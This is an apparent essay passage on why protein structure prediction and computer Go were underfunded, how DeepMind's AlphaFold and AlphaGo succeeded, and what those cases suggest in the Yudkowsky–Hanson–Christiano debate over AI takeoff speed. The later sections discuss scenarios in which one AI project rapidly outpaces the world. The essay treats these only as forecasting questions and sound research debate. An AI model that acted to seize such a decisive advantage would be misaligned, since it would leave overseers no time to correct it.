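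A delay of a year or two matters only if data was the last requirement for AlphaFold 2 to be met, and the PDB was probably big enough by 2010. The variety of the programmes' structures may have helped accuracy more than the number of them would suggest, since OpenFold learned better from varied proteins. Michalska and Joachimiak go further and credit structural genomics with enormously improving the predictions at CASP in 2020. But structural genomics can't explain the improvement from AlphaFold 1 to AlphaFold 2, because both trained on the same structures.

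The programmes also helped by providing targets for CASP, which needs a steady stream of proteins whose structures are about to be published. The American centres supplied most of them for several years. Without those targets, the field would have had a weaker test, which mattered because DeepMind liked problems with a clear score.

### Did the money fail, or did it go elsewhere?

One interpretation of this history is that a lack of money can't have held the field back, because spending a billion dollars did not solve the problem. The other is that nobody really tested how much money could help with learning to predict structures from data, because that stayed a small academic field while the money went to simulation and experiments.

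The second reading fits the budgets better. Blue Gene and Anton mostly funded work on a different question, and the Protein Structure Initiative paid for data. Employing twenty researchers at $300,000 a year each would have cost $60 million over ten years, about 8% of the cost of the Initiative's first two phases. No funder before DeepMind paid for a team like that to work on predicting structure with machine learning. AlQuraishi adds that large public programmes tend to spread their money among many groups, while DeepMind had everyone working towards the same result.

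But the first reading is right about computing. Rosetta had a lot of computing power, used it for prediction, and still improved slowly. Anton's team was very well funded and had a clear goal, but it was held back by the accuracy of the force field, which its main investment did nothing to improve. A learned-prediction team founded in 2000 would also have hit obstacles, because most protein families had few known sequences and the methods for separating direct from indirect correlations were not yet in use. The case that funders misdirected their money is therefore weak for 2000 but much stronger after 2011, when those methods worked and deep networks had begun to succeed at recognising images.

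### What a funder in 2000 had reason to prefer

In 2000, there was a good argument for simulation. If a protein's sequence determines its shape through physics, a good enough simulation must produce that shape, even for proteins with no known relatives. Computers were also getting faster at a predictable rate. In 1998, Yong Duan and Peter Kollman had simulated a microsecond of the villin headpiece on a Cray supercomputer, and the protein had partly folded. It would have been correct to expect simulations 1,000 times longer within about a decade, because Anton reached a millisecond by 2010. But nobody could have known in advance whether the force fields would be good enough for simulations that long.

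Learned prediction had less to show, but it had something. Since the early 1990s, neural networks reading alignments of related sequences had predicted which parts of a chain form helices or sheets with more than 70% accuracy. Predictions of which parts touch were still unreliable. A sensible funder might have given this work a few million dollars a year and watched for improvement. (Why even that much was rare is a separate question.)

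Experiments were the safest investment. Laboratories already knew how to solve structures, the cost per structure was likely to fall, and biologists could use the results even if prediction never worked. More importantly, the structures would be useful whichever approach to prediction succeeded. Rosetta took its fragments from them, researchers running simulations checked their results against them, and AlphaFold was trained on them. A funder in 2000 who didn't know which method would succeed had good reason to put most of the money into experiments, but not to leave so little for the prediction methods that would use the structures.

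## Why little money went to computer Go and to prediction methods

The largest prize in computer Go, worth over a million US dollars, expired in 2000 with no program close to winning it. Programmers had little hope of earning it while it was on offer, and their programs began to improve steadily after Monte Carlo tree search arrived in 2006.

### Who paid for computer Go

The early computer Go contests were small. The University of Alberta's *Computer Go Tournament Results* lists four programs at a 1984 event and ten at a 1989 event. According to computer-go.info's *Ing 1985*, eight programs, six of them from Taiwan, entered the first Ing contest in Taipei and played on 9-by-9 boards for a first prize of $2,500. The contest's founder, a Taiwanese businessman named Ing, died in 1997, and computer-go.info's *1998 ING Cup* reports that his foundation kept funding it. By then there were about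 four computer Go tournaments a year, including a major one in Japan.

Most of the programmers worked alone. computer-go.info's *Million-dollar prize on offer*, from October 1998, says that until that year every entrant had been essentially one person's work. It also carries letters from some of the programmers. Chen Zhixing, the Chinese professor who wrote HandTalk, wrote that his daughter had been the main author of a rival program, Wulu, until a professional Go player took over and became a full-time programmer in December 1996. Chen thought his daughter was too weak a player to write good Go software, which made sense when programmers had to put the knowledge in by hand. Fungo's programmer mentioned that he was 34 and had no job.

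At the last Ing championship, in November 2000, six of the fourteen programs had full-time programmers, according to one of the two accounts in computer-go.info's *2000 Ing Computer Goe World Championships*. Fungo was one of the six, so the full-time programmers didn't necessarily receive a salary.

University researchers were interested too. Almost half the papers submitted to a 1998 conference on computers and games were reportedly about Go, according to computer-go.info. But one academic working on Go part of the time could write such a paper, and there is no sign of a large university project.

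### What the Ing prize could pay for

Each year's winning program then played humans, starting with a handicap one stone smaller than the smallest any program had won with before. If it won at least two of three games, it received a prize and could try again with one stone fewer, in principle until it won the top prize with no handicap. The ordinary first prize was 200,000 Taiwanese dollars, or about US$5,000.

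Even a team certain of winning would have struggled to live on the top prize. A million dollars in 1998 is worth roughly two million today. Five people at $300,000 a year each, the salary assumed earlier for protein researchers, cost $1.5 million a year, so the prize would have covered about 16 months of work. Winning was also far from certain. According to computer-go.info, there was little prospect of anyone winning for at least ten years, and by 1999 the site reported that only one more chance remained. In 2000 it was rumoured that the competition would continue for another ten years, but it seems that it did not.

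The ordinary prize also rewarded tactics that worked well against other programs but would not have worked against a competent human. Three crucial games in 2000 were decided by one program making unreasonable invasions late in the game until its opponent failed to respond. In one of them, Go4++ played on for 90 moves after the game was effectively over, and won.

### The Fifth Generation project and IBM

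The richest organisation to work on Go before the 2010s was probably Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government programme to build parallel computers that reasoned by logic. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts its budget from 1982 to 1992 at 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million, and its staff at around 100 young engineers.

The project did write a Go program, called GOG. *Go Playing Game System "GOG"(The Sequential Version)*, from ICOT, the institute that ran the project, explains that Go was a suitable subject because a program has to search, handle ambiguous patterns and deal with exceptions. ICOT considered a chess-style search of the whole board hopeless, so GOG imitated the way a human player thinks. Researchers could change its knowledge with a special editor. ICOT's *Go Playing Game System "GOG"(The Parallel Version)*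 describes a second version for the project's own parallel machines.

It is unclear how much of the $417 million went to Go. Even 1% would have been about $4 million, several times the Ing prize. But the project was mainly about computers, and GOG was one of the programs it ran on them. S. Sei, the lead author of the report on the parallel version, is presumably the Sei Shinichi whose later program Katsunari came eleventh of fourteen in 2000.

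IBM, by contrast, hired the core of a chess team from Carnegie Mellon University in 1989 and paid it to work until Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. IBM doesn't seem to have published the total cost. Six people for eight years, again at $300,000 each a year, would come to about $14 million, not counting the purpose-built chips. IBM also put up a purse of $1.1 million for the 1997 match. That was about the same as the top Ing prize, so the big difference in spending between chess and Go was in salaries rather than prize money.

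### Why funders stayed away from Go

The best explanation for why computer Go got little money before 2006 is that nobody could see how more money would lead to a much stronger program. In chess, faster machines searched deeper and played better, so IBM could see roughly what its money would buy. In 1998, Go programs by teams of three or four people took first, second and fifth place in the Japanese tournament, so extra staff did help against other programs. Yet from 1998 the Ing winners made no further progress against human players. With hand-coded knowledge, paying a few more people would probably have produced little more than a better HandTalk.

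The neglect is harder to excuse after 2006, when programs were gaining about a stone a year. Hiroshi Yamashita forecast in 2011 that programs would soon pass the best humans, but large companies left the work to individuals, pairs and small university groups for several more years.

The 1990s belief that success was decades away may have persisted. The 1998 forecast of at least ten years was right, and even cautious, since AlphaGo took more than seventeen. But a funder who had sensibly given up on Go in 1998 would have needed a reason to reconsider in 2008.

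The lack of a market only partly explains why computer Go got little money. A few people did make a living from Go programs, but a program doesn't have to beat professionals to sell to amateurs, so there was little commercial reason to fund the last and hardest part. Go programs also had no obvious use outside Go, as AlQuraishi points out in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*.

The desire for publicity explains why IBM stayed out of Go better than it explains why Asian companies did. Of the fourteen programs in the 2000 contest, ten came from China, Japan and the two Koreas, one from Singapore, and three from Britain and the United States, though the difference is exaggerated because the contest was held in China. An American company looking for publicity at home had good reason to prefer chess. But a Japanese electronics company could have become famous at home by beating a top professional at Go, and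 none seems to have made a serious attempt. Dwango backed Zen only after DeepMind had shown that a program could beat a top professional.

### AlQuraishi's case against academic science

Protein structure prediction was a central problem in biochemistry. The researchers working on it numbered in the low hundreds, compared with a handful for Go, yet a team of about ten at DeepMind beat all of them in 2018. AlQuraishi called this "a serious indictment of academic science" and asked how anyone could have neglected such an important problem so badly.

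AlQuraishi's answer was mostly about how academics worked. Their habit of keeping methods secret between CASP rounds had grown out of the test's original design. When CASP began, prediction hardly worked, and many researchers did not know how to keep the answers out of their training data, so people could trust only the results of a blind test held every two years. By 2018 most groups could build a fair test themselves, and he wanted them to publish their methods and code between rounds and let CASP check the results later. He had released a standard dataset, ProteinNet, partly for this purpose.

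The shortage of software engineers was a separate problem. AlQuraishi thought it mattered because much of AlphaFold 1's success probably came from training large models on many machines, which is largely an engineering task.

*AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* adds that students and postdoctoral researchers come and go, while DeepMind's staff stayed in the same job for years and had little administrative work. Academics also have to build individual reputations. DeepMind's 2020 summary listed 18 joint first authors, and credit shared that widely would be of little use to young academics applying for jobs.

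AlQuraishi himself described the essay as partly a rant, and he left this commentary out of the peer-reviewed version. In academics' defense, Xu's and Marks's groups had worked out much of what AlphaFold 1 relied on, and academics invented CASP. AlQuraishi accepted in 2020 that high turnover is appropriate in a laboratory that mainly exists to train people. He also thought teams like DeepMind's were good at answering questions but poor at finding new ones, and that their speed has a drawback. Several laboratories working for ten years would have published many ideas that DeepMind either never had or tried but didn't publish.

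The two years after AlphaFold 1 provide a rough test of how much secrecy mattered. DeepMind gave two talks at the 2018 meeting, with enough detail for many groups to reproduce its results right away. Between the 2018 and 2020 contests, Baker's laboratory published a similar system, trRosetta, which is what AlQuraishi had been asking for. Other groups improved, but in 2020 they were still far behind AlphaFold 2. More openness may therefore have been enough to match AlphaFold 1, but it did not produce anything close to AlphaFold 2. However, two years is a short test, and the academics still lacked the engineers.

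### The case against drug companies

AlQuraishi was harsher about companies such as Novartis and Pfizer. They employed hundreds of thousands of people and had more use for protein structures than Google did, but had spent "virtually no resources" on predicting them. Some had private collections of structures that rivalled or exceeded the PDB for particular protein families. He compared the situation to one in which no technology company had worked on image recognition and a drug company then won the ImageNet contest. He thought the companies' lack of broad basic research might have delayed progress in biology by decades. That guess is high, given how recent many of AlphaFold 2's ideas were.

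The best defence of the companies is in AlQuraishi's second essay. Most of the cost of a new drug comes in the later stages of development, so even getting protein structures quickly and routinely would not change the business much. Designing a small-molecule drug often requires accuracy finer than one ångström and a structure with the drug attached, and AlphaFold 2 offered neither. AlQuraishi said he had never criticised the companies for missing an immediate application. He thought a strong research group would have attracted the best machine-learning researchers, who would then have been useful to the companies in other ways, as DeepMind was to Google.

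Google's experience suggests that drug companies had some financial reason to spend little on structure prediction. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, from August 2026, reports that AlphaFold brought Google prestige but little direct revenue, and that Hassabis's decision to make it widely available for free had reportedly caused friction inside the company. (DeepMind did start a drug discovery company, Isomorphic Labs, to build on the work.) A drug company in 2010 could reasonably have expected to earn little directly from such a system too. Most of the benefit went to other people's research, and private companies tend to spend too little on work that mainly benefits others.

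### Money and organisation

Academic structure prediction was not as short of money as computer Go was. If 200 researchers cost $100,000 a year each, the field was spending $20 million a year on people. DeepMind's ten researchers would have cost about $3 million a year at $300,000 each, not counting their computers. The $100,000 is a guess, but the academic total would be larger than DeepMind's at any plausible salary.

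Spreading more money across the field would therefore have been inefficient. A 10% increase in every grant might have added twenty people, divided among dozens of competing groups. If AlQuraishi was right, the same $2 million a year would have achieved more in one laboratory that could hire engineers, keep them for a decade and have everyone work on a single system. Funders could also have required groups to release their methods between contests, at almost no cost.

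Computer Go was a small field, so the obvious remedy, at least after 2006, was money for salaries rather than reorganisation. Some of the people who could have used the money were already known, because they were writing the best programs in their spare time or in very small groups.

Drug companies had plenty of money and engineers but no commercial reason to use them on protein structure prediction. A government or charity could have funded the work instead. In 2020, AlQuraishi suggested that public funders try focused teams on a few other problems, perhaps in climate science, but warned against running all research that way.

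### Why DeepMind chose these two problems

DeepMind chose its projects for different reasons. AlQuraishi noted that it put its largest resources into work that would attract attention, and Hassabis had said that the company liked well-defined problems with clear objectives and measures. Few scientific problems are like that. A Go program wins or loses, and a match against a famous professional attracts an audience. Protein structure prediction had a public ranking every two years. John Moult told Scientific American that DeepMind chose the problem because success would be clear, so that the company could "not only show the world but genuinely show themselves".

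Both problems also suited DeepMind's strengths. It could train on large archives of games and protein structures, and AlQuraishi argued that by the late 2010s the hard parts of structure prediction were almost all machine-learning problems.

The way DeepMind chose problems makes it harder to tell what its money achieved. A company that looks for problems with good data, a clear score and methods that have just begun to work will tend to start work shortly before they are solved, whether or not it speeds up the solution. Its record is therefore weak evidence of what the same money would have done in 2005, when neither Go nor protein structure prediction would have met those criteria. The large gap between AlphaFold 2 and all other entrants in 2020 is better evidence that the team made a difference.

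### The funding of CASP

CASP, the contest that made proteins attractive to DeepMind, was very cheap. NIH's grant record *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction* (2020) shows $638,701 for the year AlphaFold 2 won, and *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)* (2024) shows $638,990 four years later. Prices rose by about a fifth over those four years, so the grant lost roughly a sixth of its value. The grant began in 2012. If funding was similar every year, it totaled around $8 million by 2025, or about 1% of the cost of the Protein Structure Initiative's first two phases.

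The 2024 record lists the project's end date as 31 May 2025. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych and Moult, 2025) still names the same grant as its funding in October 2025, but the paper is about the 2024 contest.

CASP held its seventeenth round in 2026, though it is unclear who paid for it. The footer of CASP (2026) names the US National Institute of General Medical Sciences as a sponsor, but the same line appears on pages for the previous round, so it doesn't show that the grant was renewed. The organisers say the 2024 results suggested progress had levelled off. They chose the new targets from areas where deep learning still does badly, such as antibodies bound to antigens.

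Mao and Yang (2026) describe one of the winners in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. A group at Nankai University, working with the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin, came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. Its system runs several prediction programs side by side on one of the centre's largest machines and picks the best result. The centre itself supplied the news and had an interest in presenting it well. Still, the partnership gave a university group the computing specialists that AlQuraishi had found missing from academic laboratories in 2018.

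## How the dispute over AI takeoff reads the two cases

People who forecast AI progress argue about Go and protein structure prediction because both may show, on a small scale, what to expect from "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from weaker than people at most work to much stronger. A slow takeoff would give governments and companies time to learn from the failures of weaker systems, whereas in a sudden one they would have only the preparations they had already made.

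If AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 looked abrupt mainly because a rich company had entered poorly funded fields, then AI research as a whole should advance more smoothly than those fields did, because it now has plenty of money. But if DeepMind succeeded through ideas or skills that money doesn't reliably produce, a sudden advance could still catch a well-funded field unprepared.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

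Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, debated the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected a gradual revolution like the agricultural and industrial ones, built up from many people's inventions. Yudkowsky thought a single project could improve so fast that it left the rest of the world behind, a scenario known as "foom".

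In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. The program discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and got stronger. Its design was simpler than the original AlphaGo's, and one laboratory was far ahead of everyone else, which he thought shouldn't happen if progress depended on many firms sharing components. He had not predicted the program's success either, and had lost money betting against AlphaGo.

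He wrote that if nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, the reason had to be Google's special chips, DeepMind's "silo of expertise", or both. Facebook rebuilt the closely related AlphaZero on ordinary GPUs the following year, and KataGo soon surpassed that version with a fiftieth of the computing. So neither advantage stopped others for long once DeepMind had published its methods.

Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more general tool of a kind that computer science had been producing for decades. Sorting methods and linear regression also beat humans at many narrow tasks. He doubted that any small set of such tools would add up to general intelligence, so finding one more was hardly evidence either way. He had earlier argued that one secret innovation can transform a firm's product but barely changes a nation's economy, which includes so many products. A Go program is like a product,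 while software that could do almost any job would be more like a nation's economy.

In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson accepted that AlphaGo was "a lump", but thought it no lumpier than other advances in 70 years of computing. His main measure was citations. In every academic field, the most-cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations, which suggests that progress comes mostly from many small contributions. But citation counts measure how often researchers mention a paper, which may have little to do with how much it improved on the previous best performance.

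Hanson's point about narrowness fits these two cases fairly well. DeepMind could not simply apply AlphaGo to proteins, and AlphaFold 2 needed many protein-specific parts. Some techniques did carry over from other fields, including residual networks from image recognition and attention from translation. In a later comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo noted that much the same argument applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, where a simple standard design with a lot of computing beat many specialised programs. Language models fit Hanson's point less well than Go does, because a single model can do so many different tasks.

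### Christiano on fields that few people had tried

Paul Christiano also worries about advanced AI but expects it to arrive gradually. He predicted in 2018 that the world economy would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He reasons that a newcomer can make several easy improvements at once when few people are working on a problem, but that others have already made them when many people are competing for something valuable.

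In a long online debate with Yudkowsky in September 2021, he applied this to Go. Beating the best human was close to the old trend, he argued, and only the strongest 2017 program was far above it. He put that program about 3,200 Elo points above the best of 2012. At 200 points a year,

$$\frac{3200}{200} - 5 = 11 \text{ years ahead}$$

After discounting for hardware and for the way self-play exaggerates ratings, he settled on a jump of about ten years, and conceded that this was much more than the five he had first suggested. He thought such jumps happen when a large laboratory takes over a record from individual programmers.

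Yudkowsky did not accept that progress in Go had stayed so close to its trend. He suspected that people had chosen to measure it in stones afterwards because that made the past look predictable, and he thought going from strong amateur to top professional in four years was a huge leap. But he agreed that DeepMind had little competition. He said that no other team of about 15 people with a big company's chips was trying to build a system like AlphaGo, although several small groups were writing game programs. Christiano expected general AI to be different, with enormous spending on every promising route. Yudkowsky doubted that spending would reach the trillions of dollars Christiano had in mind, and thought that even if it did, the decisive system could be a prototype built outside the main effort. His examples were the Wright brothers, who spent far less than others had spent on transport,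 and the first nuclear reactor, which cost far less than people had spent on weapons research.

Yudkowsky drew a different argument from AlphaFold 2 than from AlphaGo Zero. He described AlphaFold 2 as a combination of many pieces with precedents scattered around AI research, which only DeepMind knew how to put together. That matches the ablations, in which almost no single part mattered much, and it makes AlphaFold 2 poor evidence for the power of one simple idea. He also argued that thresholds matter, because AlphaFold 1 came first but only AlphaFold 2 was accurate enough to start replacing experiments.

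Christiano said little about proteins, though they are the harder case for his view. He didn't know how many people worked on structure prediction, and he guessed that AlphaFold 2's value was fairly small.

### What the evidence should look like on each view

Neither man set out a full list of predictions about replications and old ideas, but their arguments imply some.

| Evidence | If neglect caused the jump | If rare ideas or skill caused it | Go | Proteins |
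|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort before the jump | rises steeply | no particular pattern | one or two programmers, then about 20 people | about ten people join a few hundred |
| Age of the ideas | mostly old | some new, or old ones that are hard to combine | mostly known by 2008 | several under three years old |
| Copies | soon, and much cheaper | slow, even with money | within about a year, then far cheaper | equal accuracy once the design was public, at similar cost |

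Go fits the neglect column on every row, but protein structure prediction fits it much less well. The number of researchers in the field hardly changed when DeepMind arrived, and DeepMind's rivals were still far behind in 2020 after two years to learn from AlphaFold 1. Neglect can explain AlphaFold 2 only if it means a shortage of large, well-organised teams rather than of people.

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because a cheap copy shows that other people could follow instructions, but not how long they would have taken to work out the method themselves. The age of the ideas doesn't clearly distinguish the two views either. Yudkowsky accepts that precursors exist, but argues that having most of the ingredients does not give you most of the performance. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes him saying that AlphaGo contained very little innovation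 compared with earlier AI technology and still broke the trend.

### Whether progress was sudden inside DeepMind

Issawiki also asks whether progress jumped within DeepMind, and how good the company's second-best attempt was. If the team's own versions improved in small steps, outsiders saw a jump partly because they saw few of them.

Protein structure prediction seems to have advanced in small steps. AlphaFold 2's structure module started out slightly worse than AlphaFold 1, and most of the later gains were modest. The public saw the results at two CASP assessments, two years apart. AlphaGo also improved incrementally, though quickly, between its matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. Rival programs were improving too. In January 2016 an experimental version of Zen, reportedly using neural networks, briefly reached 7 dan on the KGS server.

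Christiano expects this pattern. He says a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one, and in an important field people notice and invest before it takes the lead. He allows that a private project can put in 20 person-years before announcing anything, so outsiders see a sudden jump even though insiders saw gradual progress. But a government trying to prepare for advanced AI would also be an outsider, so progress hidden inside a project would give it no more warning than a real jump.

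*Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* similarly frames the disagreement as being about whether most of the improvement comes from existing systems moving along their own curves or from new systems that start on steeper ones. In both Go and protein structure prediction, the new system had the steeper curve. Zen and Crazy Stone were gaining perhaps a quarter of a stone a year when AlphaGo passed them.

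Language modelling, a much bigger field, also offers some evidence. Christiano estimated in 2021 that transformers were only about three times as efficient as well-tuned LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues later measured a much larger gap, which widened with scale. Their LSTMs may not have been as well tuned as possible, but the result favours Yudkowsky's view that progress is steeper. Language modelling was far from neglected by the time anyone could measure the gap.

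### Calling a field neglected only after it jumps

A reader of the 2021 debate objected that anyone can redraw the boundary of a field once the result is known. Before the Wright brothers, few people were working on heavier-than-air flight, but many were working on balloons and airships. Similarly, computer Go was a tiny part of software, which was a huge field. In 2018, a handful of groups were predicting distances between amino acids, while governments had spent billions on protein structures.

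Yudkowsky raised a similar complaint in November 2021 over EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from about two hours of play. It seemed to need about a quarter of the experience that a version of MuZero, DeepMind's earlier system, needed. Yudkowsky thought this might flatly contradict Christiano's view. Christiano answered that few people had been trying to make programs learn Atari games from so little play, that MuZero wasn't designed for it, and that twofold to fourfold gains per year were already normal in that area. His answer is reasonable, but he gave it after the result was known.

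He did name the things that should make a jump less likely: steady earlier progress, many people working on the problem, and work aimed directly at the measure being tracked. Anyone could record these beforehand. The simplest way to decide who counts as working on the problem is to include everyone paid to improve the same score, whatever their method. Computer Go then includes the developers of hand-coded programs, and structure prediction includes the Rosetta team but not the laboratories that solve structures by experiment.

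Spending also needs comparing with what success is worth. Christiano said in the debate that he would be surprised if research produced something worth far more than it cost, though a tenfold return in a case picked for its success would not surprise him. A ratio for this is

$$\text{neglect} = \frac{\text{value of success per year}}{\text{spending per year}}$$

The table applies it to the two cases. For Go, the assumed staff is five people at $100,000 a year, and the value of success is based on the estimated $14 million that IBM's chess team cost over eight years. For proteins, the table uses the earlier guess of $20 million a year for academic salaries. The PDB grew by about 10,000 entries a year in the 2010s, and each entry cost roughly $100,000, so a program that replaced a tenth of those experiments would save about $100 million a year.

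| Case | Spending per year | Value per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go, as publicity | $0.5 million | $1.75 million | 3.5 |
| Proteins, as savings on experiments | $20 million | $100 million | 5 |
| Proteins, as revenue for the developer | $20 million | little | probably below 1 |

Structure prediction looks more neglected than Go if its value includes everyone's savings, but not neglected at all if its value includes only what the developer could earn. The developer's earnings are the better measure for Christiano's argument, which relies on investors seeking profit, and by that measure AlphaFold 2 counts against him. Forecasters could get either answer by choosing the measure after the result is known, so they need to choose it beforehand.

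Comparing total spending leads to a third answer. Christiano guessed in 2021 that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research, 500 times what it spent on structure prediction. By that standard, Go and structure prediction were both small enough for his theory to allow large jumps, so neither case tests his claim about heavily funded fields.

A proper test would list many fields and their spending before anyone knew which would jump, then count the jumps at each level of spending. After AlphaGo's first wins, Hanson asked for something close to this, a dataset of software projects that would show whether AI advances are unusually large and general.

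Bets made in advance are another option, and Christiano offered to bet on almost anything. The two struggled to find a subject because both expected the existing trend to mostly continue for the next few years. Christiano later put the chance of an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. This favours Yudkowsky by a factor of at least two, but a DeepMind system had reached silver standard a year earlier, so progress was faster than Christiano expected without being especially abrupt.

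### Giving modern researchers only old ideas

AI Impacts has proposed an experiment that would separate the effects of ideas and hardware more directly. Researchers, or students who had not learned modern methods, would get today's computers but only a 1970s or 1980s understanding of neural networks. They would try to match modern results on standard AI problems, and the organisers could compare them with similar students who had learned modern methods. Issawiki, which quotes the proposal, suggests that a similar experiment could show whether computer Go would still have improved suddenly if there had been money in it.

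If the restricted group did nearly as well, hardware would seem to have been the main thing missing in the 1980s, as MIT FutureTech argues for AI in general. If it got stuck, ideas would seem more important. The result would depend heavily on the cutoff year. A group limited to ideas known by 1975 would have neither convolutional networks nor the standard method for training networks with many layers. With a 1989 cutoff, it would have both, as well as self-play from checkers, and might get quite far in Go. It would do much worse on proteins, where it would also need the mathematics for separating direct from indirect correlations.

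Researchers have run partial versions of this experiment, using old designs instead of people with old knowledge. Maddison and colleagues made a 2008-sized network far stronger just by widening it, and Clark and Storkey found that the older tanh function worked almost as well as rectifiers. Both results suggest that a group limited to old knowledge could have built a good move predictor for Go.

But everyone involved in those tests already knew that large networks were worth trying. The full experiment would need people who didn't know this, and they are hard to find now. Any student who has used a chatbot knows that very large networks work, which was the most valuable thing a Go programmer could have known in 2008. The organisers could hide the purpose of the study and give participants a fixed computing budget, so that a bigger network meant fewer attempts. Even then, participants would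 know that the problem they had been set had a solution.
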